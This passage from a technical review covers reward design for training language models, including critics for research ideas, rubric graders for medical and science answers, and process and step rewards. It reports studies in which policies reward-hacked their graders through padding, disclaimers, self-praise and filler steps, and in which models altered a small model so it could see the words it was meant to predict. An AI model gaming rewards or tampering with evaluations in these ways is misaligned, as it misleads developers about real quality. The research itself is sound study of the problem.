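where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the reward model's score and $s_d$ is the judge's score on quality $d$. Suppose an idea has a taste score of 4.5 and quality scores of 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The quality penalties add up to 1.25. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and reaches 2 at 4,000, so a 2,500-character response loses another 0.5 and ends up with 2.75. The faithfulness score also covers proposals that present expected results as established, which is the loophole that a citation critic may leave open.

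GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the LLM raters, compared ideas from the full system with ideas from versions that each lacked one component. The full system won 69 of 76 comparisons against the version without the quality judge and 51 of 76 against the version without the taste score.

The first result is striking because the version without the quality judge had trained on a model of Terra's own preferences. The full system also beat the untrained policy, but by a smaller margin, 60 to 16. This suggests that training on the taste score without quality checks made the ideas worse in Terra's view, as would happen if the policy had exploited the reward model. Comparing that version directly with the untrained policy would settle the question.

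The evidence for neutral rewriting is weaker. The full system won 45 of 76 comparisons against the version without rewriting. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. Rewriting could also introduce errors. If the rewriter repairs a flaw or drops a detail, the reward model scores an idea that the policy didn't write. Gu and colleagues recommend testing how well rewriting preserves the content.

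The two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own policies with ideas from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. One preferred the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. If the policies were no better than GPT-4.1, a split at least as uneven as 19 of 30 would occur about one time in five, and one at least as uneven as 17 of 30 more than half the time. The combined result, 36 of 60, is also compatible with chance.

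In a separate test of personalisation, each of the three LLM raters preferred ideas from the policy trained for it to ideas from the policies trained for the other two. The PhD researchers did not take part in that test, so it is still unknown whether TIGER can produce ideas suited to a particular person.

### Do ideas that look good turn out well?

Ratings of untested ideas are useful for training only if ideas that look good tend to turn out well. To test this, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about the results. Expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing who or what had produced the ideas.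 The table compares these scores with those reviewers gave the same ideas beforehand, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but none of these final differences was statistically significant when the analysis used one average score per idea. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

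The averages also don't show that reviewers' scores before execution mostly correlated only weakly with scores afterwards. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. Even a critic that perfectly predicted the scores before execution would therefore have been poor at finding the projects that succeeded, and a policy trained against it would learn to write ideas that raise expectations.

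Si and colleagues looked through the reviews for an explanation. Before execution, reviewers often judged an idea as if its experiments would work. They rarely mentioned missing baselines, high computing costs or poor generalisation until they had results. Some of the AI ideas were also unrealistic. Six proposed human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Reviewers had praised one of these ideas for its planned study with native speakers of several languages. Leaving out the six ideas did not change the main findings.

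People reading untested ideas and the LLM judges in *Ideation Arena* are thus both weak at judging feasibility. If a critic can't detect that a plan is impractical, training with that critic won't discourage such plans. Meta's trained model lost to its original version on feasibility, which is consistent with this.

The 43 ideas were all about ways to prompt language models, and results may differ in other fields. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better.

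Critics trained on published papers partly avoid the problem, because someone has carried out the work the papers describe. But failed projects often go unpublished, so these critics mostly learn to compare successes with one another. They get little training in recognising ideas that will fail, which a policy may produce in large numbers.

### Using experimental results as the reward

When experiments are fast enough, a developer can run them instead of relying on a learned critic. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns research ideas into code, runs the code and uses the measured result as the reward. In one task, the policy had to propose better ways to train a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the reward was that model's accuracy. In the other, it had to improve the training of a small language model.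 If an idea's code failed to run, the reward was 0.

GRPO raised the average accuracy in the mathematics task from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve. The policy's ideas also became less varied. In the language-model task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

The zero reward for failure helps explain this. Suppose an ambitious idea runs successfully 40% of the time and reaches 60% accuracy when it does, while a safe one runs 95% of the time and reaches 48%. Their average rewards are 0.24 and 0.46, so training favours the safe idea. A researcher who can try many ideas and keep the best would prefer the ambitious one. Average reward was the wrong target for this task, because one excellent idea is worth more than many adequate ones. The policy was not exploiting an error in the measurements.

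The same system worked better with a search method that keeps successful ideas and asks a model for variations on them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the search found a training method that reached 69.4% accuracy on the mathematics task, compared with 48.0% for the starting method. The comparison used different models as well as different methods, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the search.

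AI models can also hack measured results. Several times during early development, models changed the small language model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The team responded by fixing the evaluation settings and making the small model predict one word at a time.

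## Rubric graders in medicine and science: separating grader error from rubric gaps

Nobody can test each piece of medical advice on patients the way a developer can test an idea for training a small language model by running it. For medical and scientific questions, developers therefore often have an LLM judge grade each answer against a rubric. The score can mislead either because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something that matters. A more accurate judge reduces only the first kind of error.

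### The rubric reward

Give each criterion a weight $w_i$, positive if it describes something desirable and negative if it describes a fault. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the judge finds that the description fits the answer, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, g_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1-g_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

An answer earns points for each desirable feature it has and each fault it avoids, and the total lies between 0 and 1.

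Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug has five criteria of equal weight. Four cover content, such as the usual dose and the main side effects, and the fifth is met only if the answer makes no false claims. A short, accurate answer that covers two of the content items scores 3/5. A padded answer that covers all four but adds a falsehood scores 4/5. Even if the judge applied every criterion correctly, training would favour the answer that misinforms the patient. The two answers would tie only if the accuracy criterion had twice the weight of a content item. Further false claims would not lower the padded answer's score, because it has already lost the point for accuracy.

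### Measuring grader error

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) measured grader error and rubric gaps separately. Its team at Scale AI, which produces training data for AI models, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from an automatically generated collection. In each field they ran the training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and kept all other settings the same.

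The reference evaluation was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same answers on the same criteria as the training grader. Any difference between the panel's scores and the training grader's therefore came from how each applied the rubric.

The team also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion-level labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines accuracy on met and unmet criteria and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

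| Grader | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Macro-F1 against experts, medicine | Macro-F1 against experts, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel, unanimous verdict | – | – | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong grader matched the experts almost as well as the panel did. When the two disagree, then, the panel isn't necessarily right.

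To follow exploitation over time, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts after every 25 training steps. They identified the criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}.$$

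Here $N_i$ is 1 if the grader newly credits criterion $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $J_i$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Field | Exploitation rate, weak grader | Exploitation rate, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

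Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising until the end. But the panel's average score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and was 0.36 at step 450. Goel and colleagues had found the same divergence when they let a copy of the policy grade its research plans. For larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

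The rate can rise without the policy exploiting the grader more often. Suppose the grader wrongly credits four new criteria between each checkpoint and the next. If the policy also makes six real gains, the rate is 40%. If it makes only two, the rate is 67%, although the number of errors is the same. The rate therefore measures how much of the newly rewarded change is real, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to continue training.

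On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and barely changed afterwards.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit for a criterion and every panel member denied it. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into types. The examples in the table are invented.

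| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the warning signs and when to call a doctor. The answer gives only the warning signs. |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the answer to say that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The answer recommends only rest and fluids. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for insulin resistance as a cause of type 2 diabetes. The answer says that diabetes affects blood sugar. |

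The judges' grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so clearer instructions alone may not prevent the most common error. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both graders and both fields. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these weaknesses apply to rubric grading in general. But the similarity between fields may partly come from their method, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe each error without mentioning its subject matter.

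### A better grader can still reward worse answers

To look for gaps in the rubrics, the team compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the base model it was trained from. The three panel models judged both models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

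| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubric-free judges were still instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with those priorities, but the instructions may have made the preference for the base model look stronger than it would have been with a neutral prompt.

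Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They had an LLM classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require correctness or the absence of something undesirable carried only 8.6%. It is easier for a rubric writer to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead.

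During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges' safety ratings fell slightly. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria tended to make more false claims, with a correlation of 0.20, but the correlation with the share of claims that were false was close to zero. So as the policy met more criteria, it made more claims in total, and about the same share of them were false.

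The team notes that these results are correlational. The researchers never trained a policy on rubrics with a different balance of presence and absence criteria, so they can't say that the imbalance caused the decline. HealthBench offers an indirect comparison, because absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics. On its prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the automatically generated set. The smaller drop fits the explanation that the imbalance caused the decline, but the two sets also differ in their questions and in who wrote the rubrics.

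The strength of the grader still mattered. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### How the criteria are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the medical criteria fixed and changed only how they were combined into a reward. Training with the usual weighted sum raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria that test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. The trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the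 case.

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy extras. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming an additional item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers therefore grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. Suppose six equally weighted criteria form two groups of three. An answer that meets all of one group and none of the other scores 0.5 under either method, but one that meets two in each group scores 0.67 under the sum and 0 under grouping.

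Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on HealthBench. The untrained model still scored much higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, though its answers left out more of what HealthBench's rubrics require.

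This result complicates an obvious remedy for grader error, which is to split a compound criterion into separate items. Each item is easier to grade, but the policy can then earn credit for the easy ones and skip the hard one.

An LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria, so the scores depend on its judgment as well as theirs. The study also shows that a rubric-free judge can be an unreliable reference. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so training would look like a clear success if DeepSeek-V4-Pro were the only judge and a clear failure if GPT-5.6-luna were.

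### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which measures how far the policy has learned to write as if it could see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten answers. The researchers then compute the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of those answers, once with the rubric in view ($\ell_{\text{with}}$) and once without it ($\ell_{\text{without}}$). The gap is the average difference over 300 prompts:

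$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right).$$

If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its prompt, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write similar answers without it. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

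The answers written with the rubric in view are a hard target. In medicine, the base model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Much of what the policy had to learn was therefore which content to include without being told.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak grader's scores kept rising to the end, so they didn't show when the panel's scores had peaked. But the practical benefit of using the gap was small. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the weak grader's score peaked.

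The signal can also miss flaws in the rubric, because the target answers follow it. If the rubric rewards padding, a policy that learns to pad will move closer to the target answers. With the strong grader in medicine, the gap kept improving until the final checkpoint, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the base model.

### How soon a policy finds a bias

An ordinary LLM judge has many biases, and nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment called CHERRL in which they add a known bias to the reward:

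$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b.$$

Here $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the favoured feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. The favoured features were particular words, a warm tone with good wishes, self-praise and a fixed format. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench.

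They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the biased score had pulled away from the clean one and the favoured feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. That step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and reported the most frequent result.

| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
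| Instruction-following | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instruction-following | Warm tone | – | Never |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | – | Never |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and bad answers early in training. For example, if 20% of good answers and 32% of bad answers contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80)/(0.32/0.68), or about 0.53. A feature that often accompanies good answers becomes more common as training reinforces those answers, so the policy receives the bonus more often. If a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus has to outweigh their lower clean scores.

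In both tasks, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset. The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, although a larger bonus made the onset earlier. But this pattern rests on only six cases, and the features also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because their features were too rare. GRPO can't reinforce a feature that none of the answers in a group has. The policy might still have found these biases in a longer run.

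Once the policy had found a bias, exploitation usually spread quickly. The share of answers with the feature grew by at least 40% within 100 steps in every case except the fixed format. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Features that are harder to produce therefore take longer to spread, even after the policy discovers them.

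Developers who test a grader in short pilot runs could miss the self-praise bias, because the model began exploiting it late in training. A 400-step run would have shown nothing wrong, yet this bias did the most damage to the skills being trained. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

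Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. They gave it the answers and overall scores but not the separate bonus. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six cases, while a simpler monitor that judged sampled checkpoints one at a time missed three of the cases. The injected features are easy to recognise by comparing early and late answers, but the onset of a subtler bias, or of several at once, could be much harder to locate.

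### Hiding part of the rubric

If a rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step, the policy has many chances to learn it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward by removing a random share of the criteria at each step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could beat the others in its GRPO group just because its criteria were easier.

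They trained Qwen models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. As the reference, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token, on two benchmarks with different rubrics: the hardest part of HealthBench and ResearchQA, a science benchmark. The table shows the average scores Sonnet gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Field and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
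|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The evidence is better in science, where all six dropout runs beat the run without dropout. In medicine, the gains may be due to chance. A repeat of the 4B medical run with half the criteria dropped averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. Most of the other settings have only one run each. Dropping about 60% of the criteria in the 8B medical run gave 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none.

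Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science policy peaked near step 200 in all three runs. By step 600 its score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't run the reference evaluations needed to find the peak.

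Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the comparisons they report. The largest gain was for the 4B medical policy, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

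Dropout can't fill a gap in the rubric. If three random items from the five-item drug rubric are kept at each step, each item remains 60% of the time and counts for a third of the reward when it does, so on average the short answer still scores 0.6 and the padded one 0.8. The added noise in individual rewards may make a narrow shortcut harder to learn, but padding still raises the average reward.

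### Rewriting the rubric

Filling gaps in a rubric requires adding criteria. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before training by having an LLM look for bad answers that satisfy the rubric, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Other methods add criteria during training, in response to the policy's outputs.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compared answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version of it. For each prompt, an LLM examined eight such pairs and turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into about eight new criteria. The method added these to the human-written criteria before the next update. The table compares the method with training on the human-written rubrics alone, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The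 last row comes from a separate run on science and mathematics prompts.

| Measure | Before training | Fixed rubrics | Updated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0% | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| GPQA accuracy | 34.7% | 36.2% | 38.1% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an LLM to compare answers to general requests, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions with known answers. Training on fixed rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but none of that gain remained after adjusting for answer length. Updating the rubrics added 8.6 points to the unadjusted win rate and 2.4 to the adjusted one, so much of the unadjusted gain may come from longer answers. On GPQA, the gain over fixed rubrics amounts to about four of the 198 questions used.

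Adding the same general requirements to every rubric did not have that effect. The AlpacaEval win rate was 44.4%, slightly below that of the fixed rubrics, although the length-adjusted rate was 30.3%. Some criteria drawn from the policy's own answers were meant to discourage padding, such as avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the average update that true quality would produce and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the one that the rubric produces. Then

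$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le C \sum_{i \text{ missing}} |w_i|,$$

where $C$ depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit on the error. But the result assumes that the listed criteria and their weights are correct and that the grader applies them without mistakes. A criterion that an LLM invents from an irrelevant difference could make the error larger.

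*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a research agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Its initial rubrics are based on web search results. At each training step, an LLM reads several of the agent's answers to the same question and writes new criteria that reward useful findings or penalise faults. For example, the agent can make its citations look accurate by copying passages word for word from its sources, and a new criterion can penalise the copying.

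The 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, 15.6 points ahead of the best earlier open research agent. Most of that lead did not come from updating the rubrics. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial search-based rubrics, the average fell by at most 2 points, although the difference grew as training continued. They also found that higher training reward did not always bring better benchmark results. The reward curve is an even less reliable record of progress when the rubric changes during a run, because scores from different steps are measured against different standards.

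To limit the amount of grading, the system keeps only the added criteria on which the current answers differ most and deletes any on which they all score the same. Such a criterion has no effect on a GRPO update, but deleting it could remove a penalty that has worked. For example, once no answer copies its sources, the system deletes the criterion against copying. The policy can then start copying again without losing reward until the LLM writes a new criterion against it.

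## Scoring unfinished work: value functions and step-by-step rewards

A research agent like DR Tulu may run many searches before it writes a report that a critic can score. One score at the end doesn't show which searches helped, and GRPO gives every step of a successful run the same credit, including the wasted ones. But *AREX* (2026), a paper on training research agents, reports that many steps in a long run are routine and a few matter most for the result. Developers therefore want scores for unfinished work. They can use these scores as a baseline or as part of the reward, where errors do far more harm.

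### Baselines and bootstrapped targets

As a baseline, a value function's prediction is subtracted from the final score. Each step gets credit of $R - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the score predicted just before the step. Suppose that prediction is 0.2 too high. Every step the policy might take next then gets 0.2 too little credit, so none becomes more attractive than another. In symbols, the baseline's average effect on the update is

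$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V(s)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s) = V(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible steps $a$ always add up to 1. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy and a bad one makes them noisier, but neither changes their average direction.

The other method, called bootstrapping, uses the next prediction in place of the eventual result. A step's advantage is then

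$$A = r + V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}),$$

where $r$ is any reward that arrives at that step. Suppose an agent writes a report in three steps, and the value function overrates drafts that contain a table. The report earns 0.6, and it would have earned 0.6 without the table.

| Step | $V$(now) | $V$(next) | $r$ | Bootstrapped advantage | Final score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find sources | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
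| Add a table | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Write the conclusion | 0.9 | 0 (finished) | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With bootstrapping, the useless table gets the most credit. The conclusion loses the same amount, but this doesn't cancel the error, because any conclusion written after the table would have lost 0.3 too. The policy therefore learns to add tables. If the value function keeps learning from final scores, its prediction of 0.9 will fall towards 0.6 and the false credit will shrink.

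PPO usually blends the two methods. It adds up the bootstrapped advantages of the current and later steps, multiplying each by a further factor of $\lambda$:

$$A_t^{\text{PPO}} = A_t + \lambda A_{t+1} + \lambda^2 A_{t+2} + \dots$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the table's credit is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as with a baseline. When $\lambda$ is 0.95, a correction that arrives 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so the credit for early tokens depends almost entirely on the value function. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in a test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the usual default, and nearly as well with $\lambda$ at 1. Errors in the value function could explain this result, though the test didn't measure them. The paper also says that such predictions are hard to make for long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict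 what it has written.

### Why summing step scores rewards padding

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, usually for correctness. Developers can add these scores to the reward directly. If each step earns 0.9 and training sums the scores, five steps earn 4.5 and ten earn 9.0. A policy can therefore double its reward by splitting or padding a solution, even if the process reward model judges every step accurately.

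Mathematics is a good place to study this exploit because researchers can use an answer key to check whether solutions are getting better. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. To label the training data for their process reward model, they had another model complete each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can therefore count as correct, because a completion can still reach the right answer after it.

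The policy earned 5 for a correct final answer plus the sum of its step scores, each at most 1. Six filler steps scored at 0.9 would add more reward than a correct answer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It then wrote steps containing only an emoji or the word "nothing", and its total reward reached 146.42. The process reward model partly detected that these last steps were worthless and scored them at only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score still increased the total.

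Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. A reward model that scored only the finished solution neither helped nor hurt, presumably because the answer key already supplied the same information more accurately.

Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but a policy can still offset weak steps by adding trivial ones. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.8, and four trivial steps at 1.0 raise it to 0.9. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes this exploit in training. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%, both the reward and the number of steps kept rising. Under another scheme, which divided step rewards by the number of steps, the policy wrote each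 solution as a single step.

### Rewarding only the change in value

The same problem appeared in reinforcement learning long before language models. *ELLA* (2021) describes an agent, trained by Randløv and Alstrøm, that learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal, collecting reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that a developer can add step rewards without changing which policy is best if each reward is the change in some "potential" $\Phi$. The potential can be any function of the current state, including a value function's prediction. Without further assumptions about the task, other kinds of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. When early and late rewards count equally, the total over a run of $n$ steps is

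$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential climbs from 0.5 to 0.8, the steps earn 0.3 in total, whether there are five of them or ten. A cyclist who completes a lap is back at the same potential and has earned nothing.

The guarantee depends on the final potential, $\Phi(s_n)$. If it is 0 for every finished output, the step rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all outputs to a given prompt, so they can't favour one output over another. But if $\Phi(s_n)$ is a critic's score for the finished output, the total rises with that score. Suppose two equally good reports start from a potential of 0.5, but the critic scores the finished versions 0.8 and 0.6. The first earns 0.3 and the second 0.1, so training favours whatever raised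 the first report's score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned potential of this kind, and its derivation shows that the total step reward for an answer equals the reward model's score for the complete answer.

Training a model to write stories or research reports is still unsafe when the final potential is set to 0, because the main reward at the end comes from a learned critic. The theorem guarantees only that the step rewards don't change which policy is best under that critic. This guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes using a learned predictor as a potential, notes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the predictor is updated along with the policy.

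Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two related fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to 0, so steps above the threshold get no reward and steps below it get a negative one. The second, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. When the rewards from a step onward are added up, the later scores cancel, leaving that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps follow. This limits the reward from padding, but Delta doesn't have the 1999 guarantee because it reverses the sign of the usual shaping formula and keeps the first step's score in the total.

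With both repairs, the small model's accuracy rose to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for training on correct answers alone. Across the six models tested, the combination changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when each model gave its most likely answer. The repairs prevented the collapse, but by this measure the step scores added little beyond the answer key.

### Crediting the worst step

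In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum with the minimum. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. That step and every step before it receive its score as credit, and later steps receive 0. The table compares the two methods on an invented solution whose third step is wrong.

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
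| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
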